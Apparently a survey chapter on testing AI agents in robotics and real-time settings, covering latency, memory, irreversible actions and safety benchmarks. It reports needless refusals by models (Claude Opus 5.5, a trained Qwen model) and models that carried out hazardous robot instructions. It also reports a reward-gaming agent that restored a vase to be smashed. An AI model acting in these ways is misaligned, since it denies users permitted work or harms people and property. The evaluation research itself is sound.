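A few runs with a physical Go2 produced errors that the simulator had not. In one, the robot started with its back to the table marked with the X, facing a glass door. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the table in the door's reflection but inferred the wrong location and sent the robot towards the glass. The researchers stopped it before it hit. In another run, Opus 4.6 reasoned that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way. The bin was directly ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

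### Removing parts of the input

Testers can also remove inputs, rather than add aids, to see what the agent loses. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform for robot tasks that range from picking out a named object to handling cloth. The platform's own study of language models, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), ran GPT-6 Astra with the full set of inputs and then with one input missing.

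| Input removed | Episodes per condition | Successes with it | Successes without it | Mean decisions per episode, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action feedback | 10 | 9 | 8 | 16.7 and 35.6 |
| Depth | 10 | 9 | 8 | 16.7 and 21.0 |
| History | 4 | 4 | 2 | 27.5 and 66.5 |

The samples are tiny. The ten episodes are ten different tasks run once each. Removing feedback or depth led to only one more failure, and nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would fail that task again. The history comparison used four layouts of one task, putting a block in a box, with and without history. If history made no difference and two of the eight episodes were going to fail anyway, there would be a 21% chance that both failures were in the condition without history.

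The run records are more informative than the success rates. In both runs that failed without history, the model picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempts to place it. Those runs took more than three hours each, compared with 84 and 47 minutes for the same layouts with history. In the two layouts where the model succeeded without history, the times with and without history differed much less. History seems to matter mainly after something goes wrong, because a model that cannot see its failed attempts will repeat them.

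"Removing feedback" took away only a written comparison between the movement the model had asked for and the one that took place. The model still received new pictures and the robot's measured position after each action. Without the comparison, the average episode took 58 minutes, up from 33.

A much larger test supports the view that depth adds little on average. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent ran 2,100 episodes of RoboDojo, another set of simulated robot tasks, with and without depth images. Its success rate was 52.4% with them and 51.6% without. The gain was largest on tasks that need precision, where the success rate rose from 37.3% to 41.0%. On a real robot, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to grasp a towel it was trying to fold without depth readings, but succeeded when it had them. They report this as a case study and give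 no success rate.

Poor image quality can lower performance more than missing depth information. Huang and colleagues dropped frames, covered part of the lens and added noise in instruction-following tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol performed almost equally with clean images, scoring 0.97 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with degraded images their scores fell to 0.76 and 0.18.

### Acting to find out

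To find out how stiff a spring is, someone has to hang a weight on it and measure how far it stretches, because stiffness isn't visible to a camera. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 simulated science experiments built around such properties. The agent gets a goal, such as finding the concentration of an acid, but no method. It chooses the instruments, operates them with a robot arm, reads their dials and displays through three cameras, and decides when it has enough readings. It then submits one result with the supporting readings, which the system compares with its own log.

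The hidden value changes in every episode, so the agent can't recall it from training. On the 30 tasks that require a specific quantity, the best fixed guess would fall within tolerance only 4% of the time. The other five tasks require the best result possible with the equipment, such as the bridge that carries the most weight.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7% (late 2026). None of the other four models exceeded 8.6%. To find out why, Gao and colleagues took over parts of the work on five of the tasks.

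| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read it, following a written method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments, following a written method | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from readings given as text (27 tasks) | 96% | 96% | 100% |

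The agents knew the physics but could not get the readings, because they dropped parts, knocked things over or missed keys. A robot that handles objects badly therefore also gets less information. The written method did not help, and it seemed to hurt performance when the equipment was handled for the agents, since they followed the steps without checking the bench and read a pointer before it stopped moving. The percentages are consistent with about ten runs per condition, so GPT-6 Astra's drop from 90% to 80% is probably a difference of one run, and only Kimi K3's drop is large.

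As with the digits, agents often stopped looking too early. On the five tasks where the goal is the best possible result, agents measured at most one design in 80% of runs. About half of the unsuccessful runs that agents ended themselves had more than a third of the budget left.

### Remembering a long history

An agent that has observed everything it needs may still fail to use that information later. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on simulated household tasks and attributed 91 to memory failures. In 35, the agent had forgotten a visual detail, such as where an object was. In 31, it had failed to record what an unsuccessful action revealed, for instance that a drawer was locked. In 18, it had overlooked a change in the environment, and in 7, it had not applied a lesson from earlier tasks.

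The benchmark has 2,554 episodes, each built around one of these failures. The model receives a record of earlier activity in a simulated home and then a new task that depends on it. In one episode, a book moves from the bed to a box and then to a desk, and the model later has to fetch it. In another, the record shows a misplaced knife and spoon being moved to a drawer, and the model has to decide where a fork goes. Unrelated activity surrounds the crucial event and makes it harder to find. Because the record already contains that event, the test does not depend on whether the model would have looked in the right place.

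Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 64.2%. It succeeded in 75% of the episodes that required applying a lesson, 67% of those about visual details and 61% of those about failed actions, but only 54% of those in which something had moved or changed and it had to replace an old fact. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The test of visual memory largely measures how well models remember descriptions. To fit the long records into the models' input, Liang and colleagues kept the full history as text but included only the latest picture. When they added as many old pictures as would fit, GPT-5.4-mini's average score on 800 episodes fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, while the amount of input grew almost fivefold. A memory system that kept separate records of places, events and rooms raised the same model's score from 35.3% to 58.9% on the full benchmark. As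 with ARC-AGI-3, the score depends partly on what the harness stores.

Not every task needs a long memory. Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record during robot-arm tasks, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some weaker models improved. The current image shows most of what matters on a small tabletop, but not in a home with closed drawers and several rooms.

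### What the screen leaves out

A software agent sometimes can't see the button it needs because the button is further down the page. In *Chart the Invisible*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents for the next action in 218 situations collected from 55 phone apps. In 26 of them, the target was visible and the agent only had to tap it. In the other 192, the target was partly or wholly off screen, so the agent had to swipe first. The agents chose correctly 90.1% of the time when a tap was enough and 42.9% when they had to swipe (October 2026). In about 84% of the failed swipe cases, they tapped something visible but wrong.

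The researchers then trained a small model to mark the parts of the screen that scroll. On 18 complete tasks, with three agents and three runs of each task, the marks raised the average success rate from 64.8% to 82.7%. In a separate test of single decisions, marks drawn by people helped no more than the model's imperfect ones. Some of the remaining errors must therefore come from the decision to swipe, since the agents already knew where they could swipe.

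An app's screen may show little or no sign of a change in its state, even after scrolling. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) gives the example of a saved and an unsaved file, whose windows may differ by only one character in the title bar. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses 800 pairs of app histories to test models that predict the next screen, which some agents use for planning. Both histories in a pair end on the same screen and continue with the same action, such as "paste", but the results differ because of something not shown, such as the text on the clipboard. A model that receives only the current screen must make the same prediction for both, so it cannot get both right. Giving the models the whole history fixed only a limited part of the problem, whereas stating the hidden fact directly fixed most of it.

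## Time that passes while the model thinks

*Latency* is the time between an observation and the action chosen in response to it. If a model takes five seconds to choose an action, it acts on an observation that is five seconds old. By then, a mug seen in a camera picture may have rolled off the table, or somebody else may have bought the ticket the model was trying to buy. Evaluators can ignore latency in a written exam because the questions stay the same while the model reasons.

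Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot takes 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The models in their Embody experiments gave 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. They would have needed 7 to 14 minutes to produce the 166 commands required for two seconds of balance.

### Why the balance tests paused the simulator

The researchers paused the simulator while a model worked out its next motor command, so the score depends on how good the commands are. If the simulator had kept running, the robot would probably have fallen before the second command, and good and bad models would have scored about the same.

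Berman and colleagues treat the paused scores as an upper bound, an estimate of what the models could do if they responded faster. Such a score is nearly useless as a forecast for a physical robot today, because a physical robot can't be paused mid-fall. It is also an uncertain forecast for faster models, because developers often gain speed by using a smaller model or less reasoning, and either may make the commands worse. During a pause, a model can reason for a minute about each movement without penalty, so the test doesn't measure whether it can decide well under time pressure.

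The pause matters much less when the model writes a controller in advance, because the controller's speed does not depend on the model's. The arm tests, in which nothing had to balance, ran without a pause.

### Measuring the delay

Embody did not formally study latency, but its logs provide rough figures. Without reasoning, most turns took 2 to 8 seconds when the model received only text and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two pictures. The rate of 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second therefore fits a model that receives the robot's sensor readings as numbers, and a model that also received camera images would be slower. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. Average latency doesn't show these long waits, but a single one may be enough for the model to lose control of a moving robot.

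The model's response may also take effect some time after it arrives. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish response latency, which ends when the response arrives, from *action age*, which ends when the action takes effect. In one of their games of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it had moved down before the turn took effect, and the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

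A simulator can charge for thinking time by running on for the same period before it carries out the action. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, give the rule

frames lost = ⌈thinking time × frame rate⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole frame. Four seconds of thought at 30 frames a second cost 4 × 30 = 120 frames. The researchers applied the rule to HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind, and scored agents by the share of the objects' value they saved. The table shows some of the results for fire. The thinking times are averages over all three hazards, and the frames follow from them.

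| Agent | Thinking time per decision | Frames lost | Value saved, world paused | Value saved, time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 s | 392 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 120 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 77 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0.00 s | 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

In the fire scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of all the agents when the simulation paused while they thought, and one of the worst when it kept running. All three language models are old, but the reversal doesn't depend on their age. Across the three hazards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged four actions per episode when the simulation kept running, compared with 26 for the fixed rules.

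How much a delay matters also depends on what the robot or character does in the meantime. In HAZARD, the agent stands still while the model thinks. In the games that Pan and colleagues used, the last command stays in force, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy while the model works out whether to jump. Standing still is safe in an empty corridor but not on a level crossing, so testers have to choose a default and report it.

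### Three clocks

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, compare three ways of running the clock. A *paused clock* stops the world while the model computes and so tests its decisions alone. A *wall clock* lets the world run for as long as the response really takes, and the score then measures the deployed system, including its servers. A *token clock* moves the world forward according to how much the model writes. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the test converts tokens into seconds at one rate for every model. If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the delay is

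Δ*t* = *n* / (*B* × *f*)

where *f* is the number of observations per simulated second and *B* is the number of tokens a model can generate between two observations. The researchers used one observation a second and 64 tokens per observation, so a model that reasons for 320 tokens acts five seconds late. Reasoning that the user never sees counts too.

The benchmark has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without overspending. The model gets a screenshot with the clickable elements marked, so that trouble finding a button doesn't obscure the effect of time. The table gives the success rates of two models at high reasoning effort (October 2026).

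| Clock | What moves the world forward | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | Nothing, while the model computes | 70% | 70% |
| Token | One second for every 64 tokens | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | The actual time to respond | 14% | 24% |

The two models did equally well with unlimited time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on the wall clock. The percentages are consistent with one run of the 50 tasks per condition, so the ten-point gap on the wall clock is five tasks and the four-point gap on the token clock is two.

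More reasoning helped all six models tested on the paused clock, but its effect varied when thinking time counted. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%. High effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 16 points on the paused clock but lowered it by 8 points on the wall clock.

Among twelve models tested in real time, the highest success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra solved 36% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, the largest share of any model. It solved 52.2% of the web tasks, compared with 7.3% for 27 people, who had to read unfamiliar rules under time pressure. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds per action.

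### Fast models and good models

RealtimeBench, without the hyphen, is a separate benchmark by Pan and colleagues. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models receive the state of the game as text and choose from a list of legal actions. They are scored from 0 to 100 on progress towards a fixed target. A third of the tasks are reserved for final testing.

*The World Won't Wait* mainly compares GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which scores the available actions instead of writing text. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six games when the games paused for a response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51 (October 2026). Scores usually fell when the games ran live, but Jev's score in a Flappy Bird-style game did not. That game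 lets the model schedule several flaps in advance, which may protect it from delay.

Speed alone did not produce good play. StartLux 27B had the highest live average of any model, 16.62, and responded in 0.82 seconds. JevK5 4B responded faster, in a quarter of a second, but scored 7.42.

Testers can run the same task at several speeds to find out how much of a failure is due to slowness. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) does this with 100 small visual games, such as one where the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Coding agents wrote the games, and other agents checked that each was solvable and that a player could not avoid the time pressure, for example by stopping the moving parts. GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort solved 9% of the hardest versions at normal speed, 17% when the games ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower, 57%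 at sixty-four times slower and 75% when they paused (October 2026).

Slowness therefore caused most of GPT-6 Astra's failures, but it still failed a quarter of the games when they were paused while it thought. The weaker GPT-6 Luna had more trouble with the tasks themselves. Across all difficulty levels, pausing raised its success rate from 6.0% to only 29.8%. Part of its remaining difficulty was learning unfamiliar controls. In the games that required this, giving it written rules raised its live success rate from 11.3% to 16.2%.

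The gap between 57% and 75% for GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, because when a game runs sixty-four times slower, a ten-second response takes only 0.16 seconds of game time. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything moves. For comparison, one of the researchers tried 20 of the games at normal speed without having seen them before and solved nine.

The oldest of these benchmarks, from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, November 2025), uses a token clock with much longer steps. Its three games advance by one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the agent generates. If the agent has no action ready, the game uses a default action, such as moving straight ahead. The researchers compared a reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, with a planning agent, which could reason across several steps. They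 ran each setting 32 times and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

The reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The planning agent scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step. With 4,000, it scored 0.05 because it acted on plans for a situation that no longer existed. Both agents used DeepSeek models that are now well out of date, but the trade-off between answering early and reasoning for longer still applies to newer models.

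### Whether seconds or tokens should count

A wall-clock score is hard to reproduce because the same model can respond at different speeds. Berman and colleagues saw latency change with both load and provider, and new servers can raise the score without any change in the model. A company that publishes a score in October may therefore be unable to repeat it in March, and a laboratory with a poor connection will underrate every model it tests. The token clock avoids these problems because it counts 500 tokens as the same amount of time on any machine.

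The token clock also hides differences in speed that matter to users, because it counts the same time per token for every model. In one game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds on its first move, or about 120 tokens a second. The DeepSeek models that Wen and colleagues timed took 0.047 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second, and would have taken 71 seconds to write that much. At its rate of 64 tokens a second, the token clock would count 23.5 seconds in both cases.

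Wen and colleagues defend the token clock by showing that a straight-line fit to token count explains 99.86% of the variation in running time in their data. But these are total times for whole runs of one company's models on that company's servers, and totals average out the variation between single responses. The fit supports using the clock to compare two agents built on the same models, as the researchers do. They warn that using it to compare different models may be unfair, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

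The token clock also can't test every kind of model. Tang and colleagues had to leave out decision models, which had the best scores in Pan and colleagues' live games, because these models don't report token counts. Streaming models, which developers build for fast conversation, ranked lower on the token clock than on the wall clock. Tang and colleagues infer that efficient servers may explain part of their higher wall-clock rank. This is a reason not to credit streaming models with better judgement, but server speed still matters to someone choosing a system to watch a conveyor belt.

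The wall clock is therefore the right one for deployment decisions, provided the testers report the date, the provider and the spread of response times. A token clock suits comparisons of two prompts or harnesses with the same model. Neither clock gives much idea of how a faster model would perform, but testers can estimate this by running the game at several speeds, because slowing a game sixteen times gives the model about the same advantage as making it respond sixteen times faster. Aggarwal and Welleck's results suggest that a future model that decides as well as GPT-6 Astra and responds sixteen times faster would solve about 48% of their hardest games, and this forecast remains useful after the servers have changed.

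Software agents that handle email and appointments have the same problem, though events around them unfold more slowly. *Gaia2* (2026) tests such agents in a simulated environment where messages arrive and circumstances change while they work. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, time flows continuously in every scenario and many tasks have time limits. An agent may have to act at a set time or when a particular event occurs, so it can fail by acting too early or too late.

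*Gaia2* uses a compromise between a paused clock and a real-time one. The simulation stops while the model generates a response, then moves its clock forward by the time the response took. A slow model still loses time, but the design is meant to keep server outages and request limits from distorting the score. The same method would suit many simulated robots.

### Doing the thinking beforehand

Many systems avoid the delay by finishing the slow reasoning before the timed run starts. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for two physical robot arms with three cameras. The eight tasks included plugging in a charger, removing a bottle cap and packing shoes in a box. During development, the model could try its program on the robot, test parts of it in simulation, or ask a person to guide the arms through the movement. For each task, people could reset the scene at most ten times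 for the model's own attempts, not counting resets for human demonstrations.

The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times without the model. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (November 2026). The charger program succeeded every time, the program for packing bread succeeded 25 times, and the other six succeeded 27 to 29 times each. Runs averaged between 0.97 and 2.27 minutes, depending on the task. Developing the charger program had taken 2.6 hours, but this did not add to the time each run took.

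The frozen programs still used the cameras, so they could adjust to where an object lay, but their rules for doing so were fixed. The 92% success rate therefore measures how reliable the programs are on the tasks the model developed them for, after hours of practice and some human help. It doesn't measure how the model would react to a surprise. It is also weak evidence of how consistently the model writes good programs, because each program came from a single round of development. In a preliminary study of the charger task, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on how the researchers organised development, with only one round for each approach.

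An agent can also write its program while the clock is running. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code during their live games, its success rate rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the keys in the picture and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Such a test measures whether an agent can recognise which part of a task is urgent and automate it. Testers can learn little from it about tasks in which a script can't reliably extract the information it needs from the picture.

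A slow model can prepare written advice instead of code. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused copies of the games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1 Sol took no part in the live games. The gain is a result of the two models working together, and most of the distance to the target remained.

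### Thinking while something else acts

Preparation works badly when events are unpredictable, so some systems keep a fast component acting while a slow one reasons. In the token-clock games of Wen and colleagues, a combined agent ran two language models at once. One planned at length, and the other read the unfinished plan before choosing each move. At the tightest time limit, the combined agent scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for planning alone. It also came first in all three games when they ran on a wall clock, but each step then lasted six minutes, far longer than almost any robot could wait.

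Zheng and colleagues built a similar agent for HAZARD. It carries out a cached plan at once, while a language model checks in the background whether the current action still makes sense. When the test counted thinking time, this agent saved 44% of the objects' value on average, while the best agent that waited for a language model saved 25%. Its reported latency of 0.38 seconds covers only the time the body spends waiting. The background model may take much longer to detect a mistake, so a safety test would also have to measure how long a wrong action continues before the correction arrives.

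Another approach is to call the large model only when a new decision is due. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (Chen, Fang and Liu, 2026) tests this on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that require remembering something no longer visible, such as which container hides a cube. GPT-6 Astra chooses the next subtask, and a VLA carries it out in bursts of 16 simulator steps. After each burst, a small vision-language model checks whether the subtask is finished. GPT-6 Astra is called again only when the subtask passes this check or a special event occurs.

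The system succeeded in 633 of 800 episodes, or 79% (November 2026). Episodes averaged 81 seconds, about 25 bursts of movement and 3.63 calls to GPT-6 Astra. That is 85% fewer calls than one per burst. However, an agent that made a new decision after every burst would have followed different paths and might have had a different success rate.

The system makes fewer calls but still does not run in real time, because the simulator pauses whenever GPT-6 Astra thinks. In early runs without the pause, the VLA used up the 1,300-step limit in most episodes before GPT-6 Astra responded. The published score therefore measures how well the three components divide the work when planning time is not counted.

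The system succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes on the task that most obviously depends on timing, which is to press a button when a moving cube makes a specified pass of a target, such as its third. GPT-6 Astra's slowness cannot explain the failures, because the environment was paused during each call to the model. Chen and colleagues have not established whether the planning, the monitoring or the movement was at fault.

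Calling the model more often may also give better results when the world is paused while the model reasons. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra commanded the arm directly and succeeded in 737 of the 800 episodes, or 92%, with 9.5 calls per episode. The two systems differ in too many ways for the number of calls alone to explain the gap. To find out which works better without the pause, someone would have to run both on tasks where the scene keeps changing while GPT-6 Astra reasons.

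## Actions that cannot be undone

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only with time, effort or money that the test must count. A robot that reaches for a mug too late can usually try again, but a second attempt is pointless if it has smashed the mug on a stone floor or if a software agent has deleted the only copy of a file. Most damage falls between easily reversible and permanent. Wiping up a puddle takes a minute, and replacing a smashed mug takes a trip to the shop, though a mug painted by the owner's grandmother cannot be replaced.

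### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state *s* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *s*) = max E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *s*, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over every policy the agent could follow. If a robot is certain to dry a wet floor in ten steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of the dry floor is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If no policy ever gets the floor dry, it is 0. With γ set to 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and *R* is the best available chance of ever getting back. The measure counts steps but no other costs, so the price of a new mug needs a separate entry.

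An obvious penalty for damage is 1 − *R*, with *s* as the undamaged state. But this penalty can reach its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state into account. It compares the actual state *x* with a baseline *y*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and averages the loss of reachability over the set *S* of all states:

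*d*(*x*; *y*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*y*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

Suppose a world has only two vases, each intact or broken, so that it has four states, and γ is 1. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. The simpler penalty is 1 in both cases. Under relative reachability, breaking the second vase still adds less to the penalty (0.25) than breaking the first (0.5). Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the states people value most.

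The researchers designed relative reachability as a training penalty that they subtract from the task reward, so an agent may still do something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, when the reward is high enough. In one of their small grid worlds, a box blocked the agent's path. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Either way, the agent would end up on the other side of the box and could not return exactly to the starting state. A simpler penalty, based only on whether such a return was possible, therefore treated both choices the same, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

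The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. But a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent driving a car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it. Testers also have to choose a baseline. A checker that compares a kitchen before and after an episode will count a cup that somebody else broke as damage by the robot.

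Outside such small worlds, nobody can calculate relative reachability exactly. The calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other state, and a simulator to show what would have happened otherwise. A room with 100 vases, each intact or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, even without counting the robot's positions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. Testers can do this by hand by listing a few conditions that matter, such as an intact mug, an existing file and an unchanged account name, and recording after each episode whether each still holds and what it would take to restore it.

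### What irreversibility does to a score

Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of success each time it tries to put a glass on a shelf. If somebody supplies a new glass after every failure, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose there is only one glass, and each failure has an even chance of breaking it. A try then succeeds with probability 30%, fails harmlessly with probability 35%, and ends the attempt for good with probability 35%. The chance of success within five tries is

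0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.46

Further tries hardly help. Even with unlimited tries, the chance of success is 0.3 / 0.65, still about 46%, whereas with new glasses it approaches 100%.

Resets can also cause an evaluation to rank the wrong agent first. The table adds a more careful robot that succeeds less often per try but never breaks anything.

| Robot | One try | Five tries, new glass each time | Five tries, one glass |
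|---|---|---|---|
| 30% success, half of failures break the glass | 30% | 83% | 46% |
| 25% success, never breaks the glass | 25% | 76% | 76% |

Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts is misleading when the tester can reset the environment between attempts but the user cannot. This scoring is fair when an agent writes a program in a scratch folder, because the user can also discard failed drafts. It is also fair when a robot rehearses in a simulator, as long as the score is presented as a measure of the rehearsal. Tsui and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 rerun its scripts on a simulated arm until they worked. The resulting score of 84.9% was an upper bound on what the same procedure would achieve with one real glass, which a failed attempt could break.

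The arithmetic also assumes that each try is independent of the last. An agent that fails because it is wrong about where the shelf is will fail again in the same way. *AquaMend* (2026), a study of how agents recover from false beliefs about their surroundings, reports that blind retries succeeded in 25.2% of the episodes in which every action was reversible, while restarting succeeded in 79.9%.

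Scoring only first attempts removes the benefit of resets. In its test of simulated humanoids, Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice episodes per task and then scored one run in each of ten new scenes. But the careless robot in the table still ranks above the careful one on first-attempt score, even though it breaks a glass in 35% of first attempts and the careful one breaks none, so the tester has to record damage as well. A user who needs the robot every day will also want to know how likely it is to succeed every time, which takes more episodes to estimate.

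A tester can include damage in the definition of success. When the humanoid pours water through a coffee dripper, it succeeds only if at least 150 ml goes through and it spills at most 5%. The spill limit for watering plants is 20%. A tester can instead subtract points for damage, but must then decide how many delivered mugs make up for a broken one. Reporting damage separately lets readers make that decision based on what the mugs are worth to them.

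### Stopping a robot before it does damage

Someone must be able to stop the robot when tests use real hardware. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe robot-testing software that passes every action through a series of *guards* before the robot carries it out. A guard can change an action or reject it and end the episode. One common guard reduces commands that exceed the hardware's limits, and another limits how far the robot can move in a single action. To show why such protection is needed, they cite the early evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, where unsafe actions damaged the hardware and eventually halted the tests.

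Guards such as emergency stops affect the score. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 20 episodes and an emergency stop ends another 4, its success rate is 40%. Leaving out the stopped episodes would raise the rate to 50% and reward the agent for its most dangerous failures. Testers should therefore count stopped episodes as failures, but list them separately, because an overcautious guard may also stop a harmless movement. If a guard silently shortens a violent movement instead, the episode may go on to succeed. The score then measures the model and the guard together, and only a record of the original commands shows what the model would have done without the guard.

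### Credit for refusing and asking

Sometimes the best response to a request is to do nothing, but a test that gives credit only for finished tasks counts a refusal as a failure. A test that gives credit for refusals also needs to include safe tasks, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get full marks.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combines 450 hazardous tasks in a simulated home with 300 safe ones for comparison. Of nine agent designs tested with GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that named specific objects and actions. Six designs never refused these tasks, but they achieved the hazardous goal between 16% and 60% of the time because some were more competent than others. A low rate of harm is therefore weak evidence of safety when an agent is also bad at ordinary tasks, and the rate may rise as the agent improves. GPT-4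 is long out of date, but evaluations still need safe tasks for comparison.

Ordinary requests can also involve hazards. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts 388 risks into 161 simulated household scenarios and checks whether the model handles each one at the right point in the task. Checking only the final scene would miss a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, even though the apple has already touched the dirt. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but completed only 33.8% safely. It took 81.5% of the precautions that belonged after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that had to come before, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the burner. The second kind matters more for irreversible harm, because moving the bottle doesn't help once a fire has started.

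Asking GPT-4o to identify risks before planning left the share of tasks it completed safely at 33.8%, while its overall completion rate fell to 53.8%. When told exactly which safety conditions to meet, it completed 67.5% of the tasks safely, so its main difficulty was noticing the hazards.

*A Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026) found that tests of physical safety were still concentrated in household simulators. Leet and colleagues (October 2026) have since tested six newer models on a real two-armed robot. They gave each model four unsafe instructions, 20 times each, and a "give up" command that let it end the trial and state a reason. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll in most trials. The other three instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster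 and a lithium power bank in water, and no model refused any of them more than once in 20 trials.

The refusal rate does not show why the models went ahead. The instruction called the power bank a "black brick", so a model may have failed to recognise it. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate recognition from response. They showed models single pictures or short sequences from generated videos and had them choose whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, ask for missing information or refuse. For sequences, the model could also choose to recover from a failure by itself or call a person. Recovering by itself was the right answer only if the failure had caused no irreversible harm and the robot had a workable remedy. For full credit, the model had to choose the right response, identify any hazard and propose a suitable next action.

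Claude Opus 5.5 had the best full scores, 56.1% on pictures and 61.5% on sequences (November 2026). It never chose simply to proceed with a harmful request. But when proceeding was the right answer, it chose something else in 49.2% of the pictures and 42.1% of the sequences. After the researchers trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples, its full score on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but its rate of needless caution also rose, from 47.4% to 71.9%.

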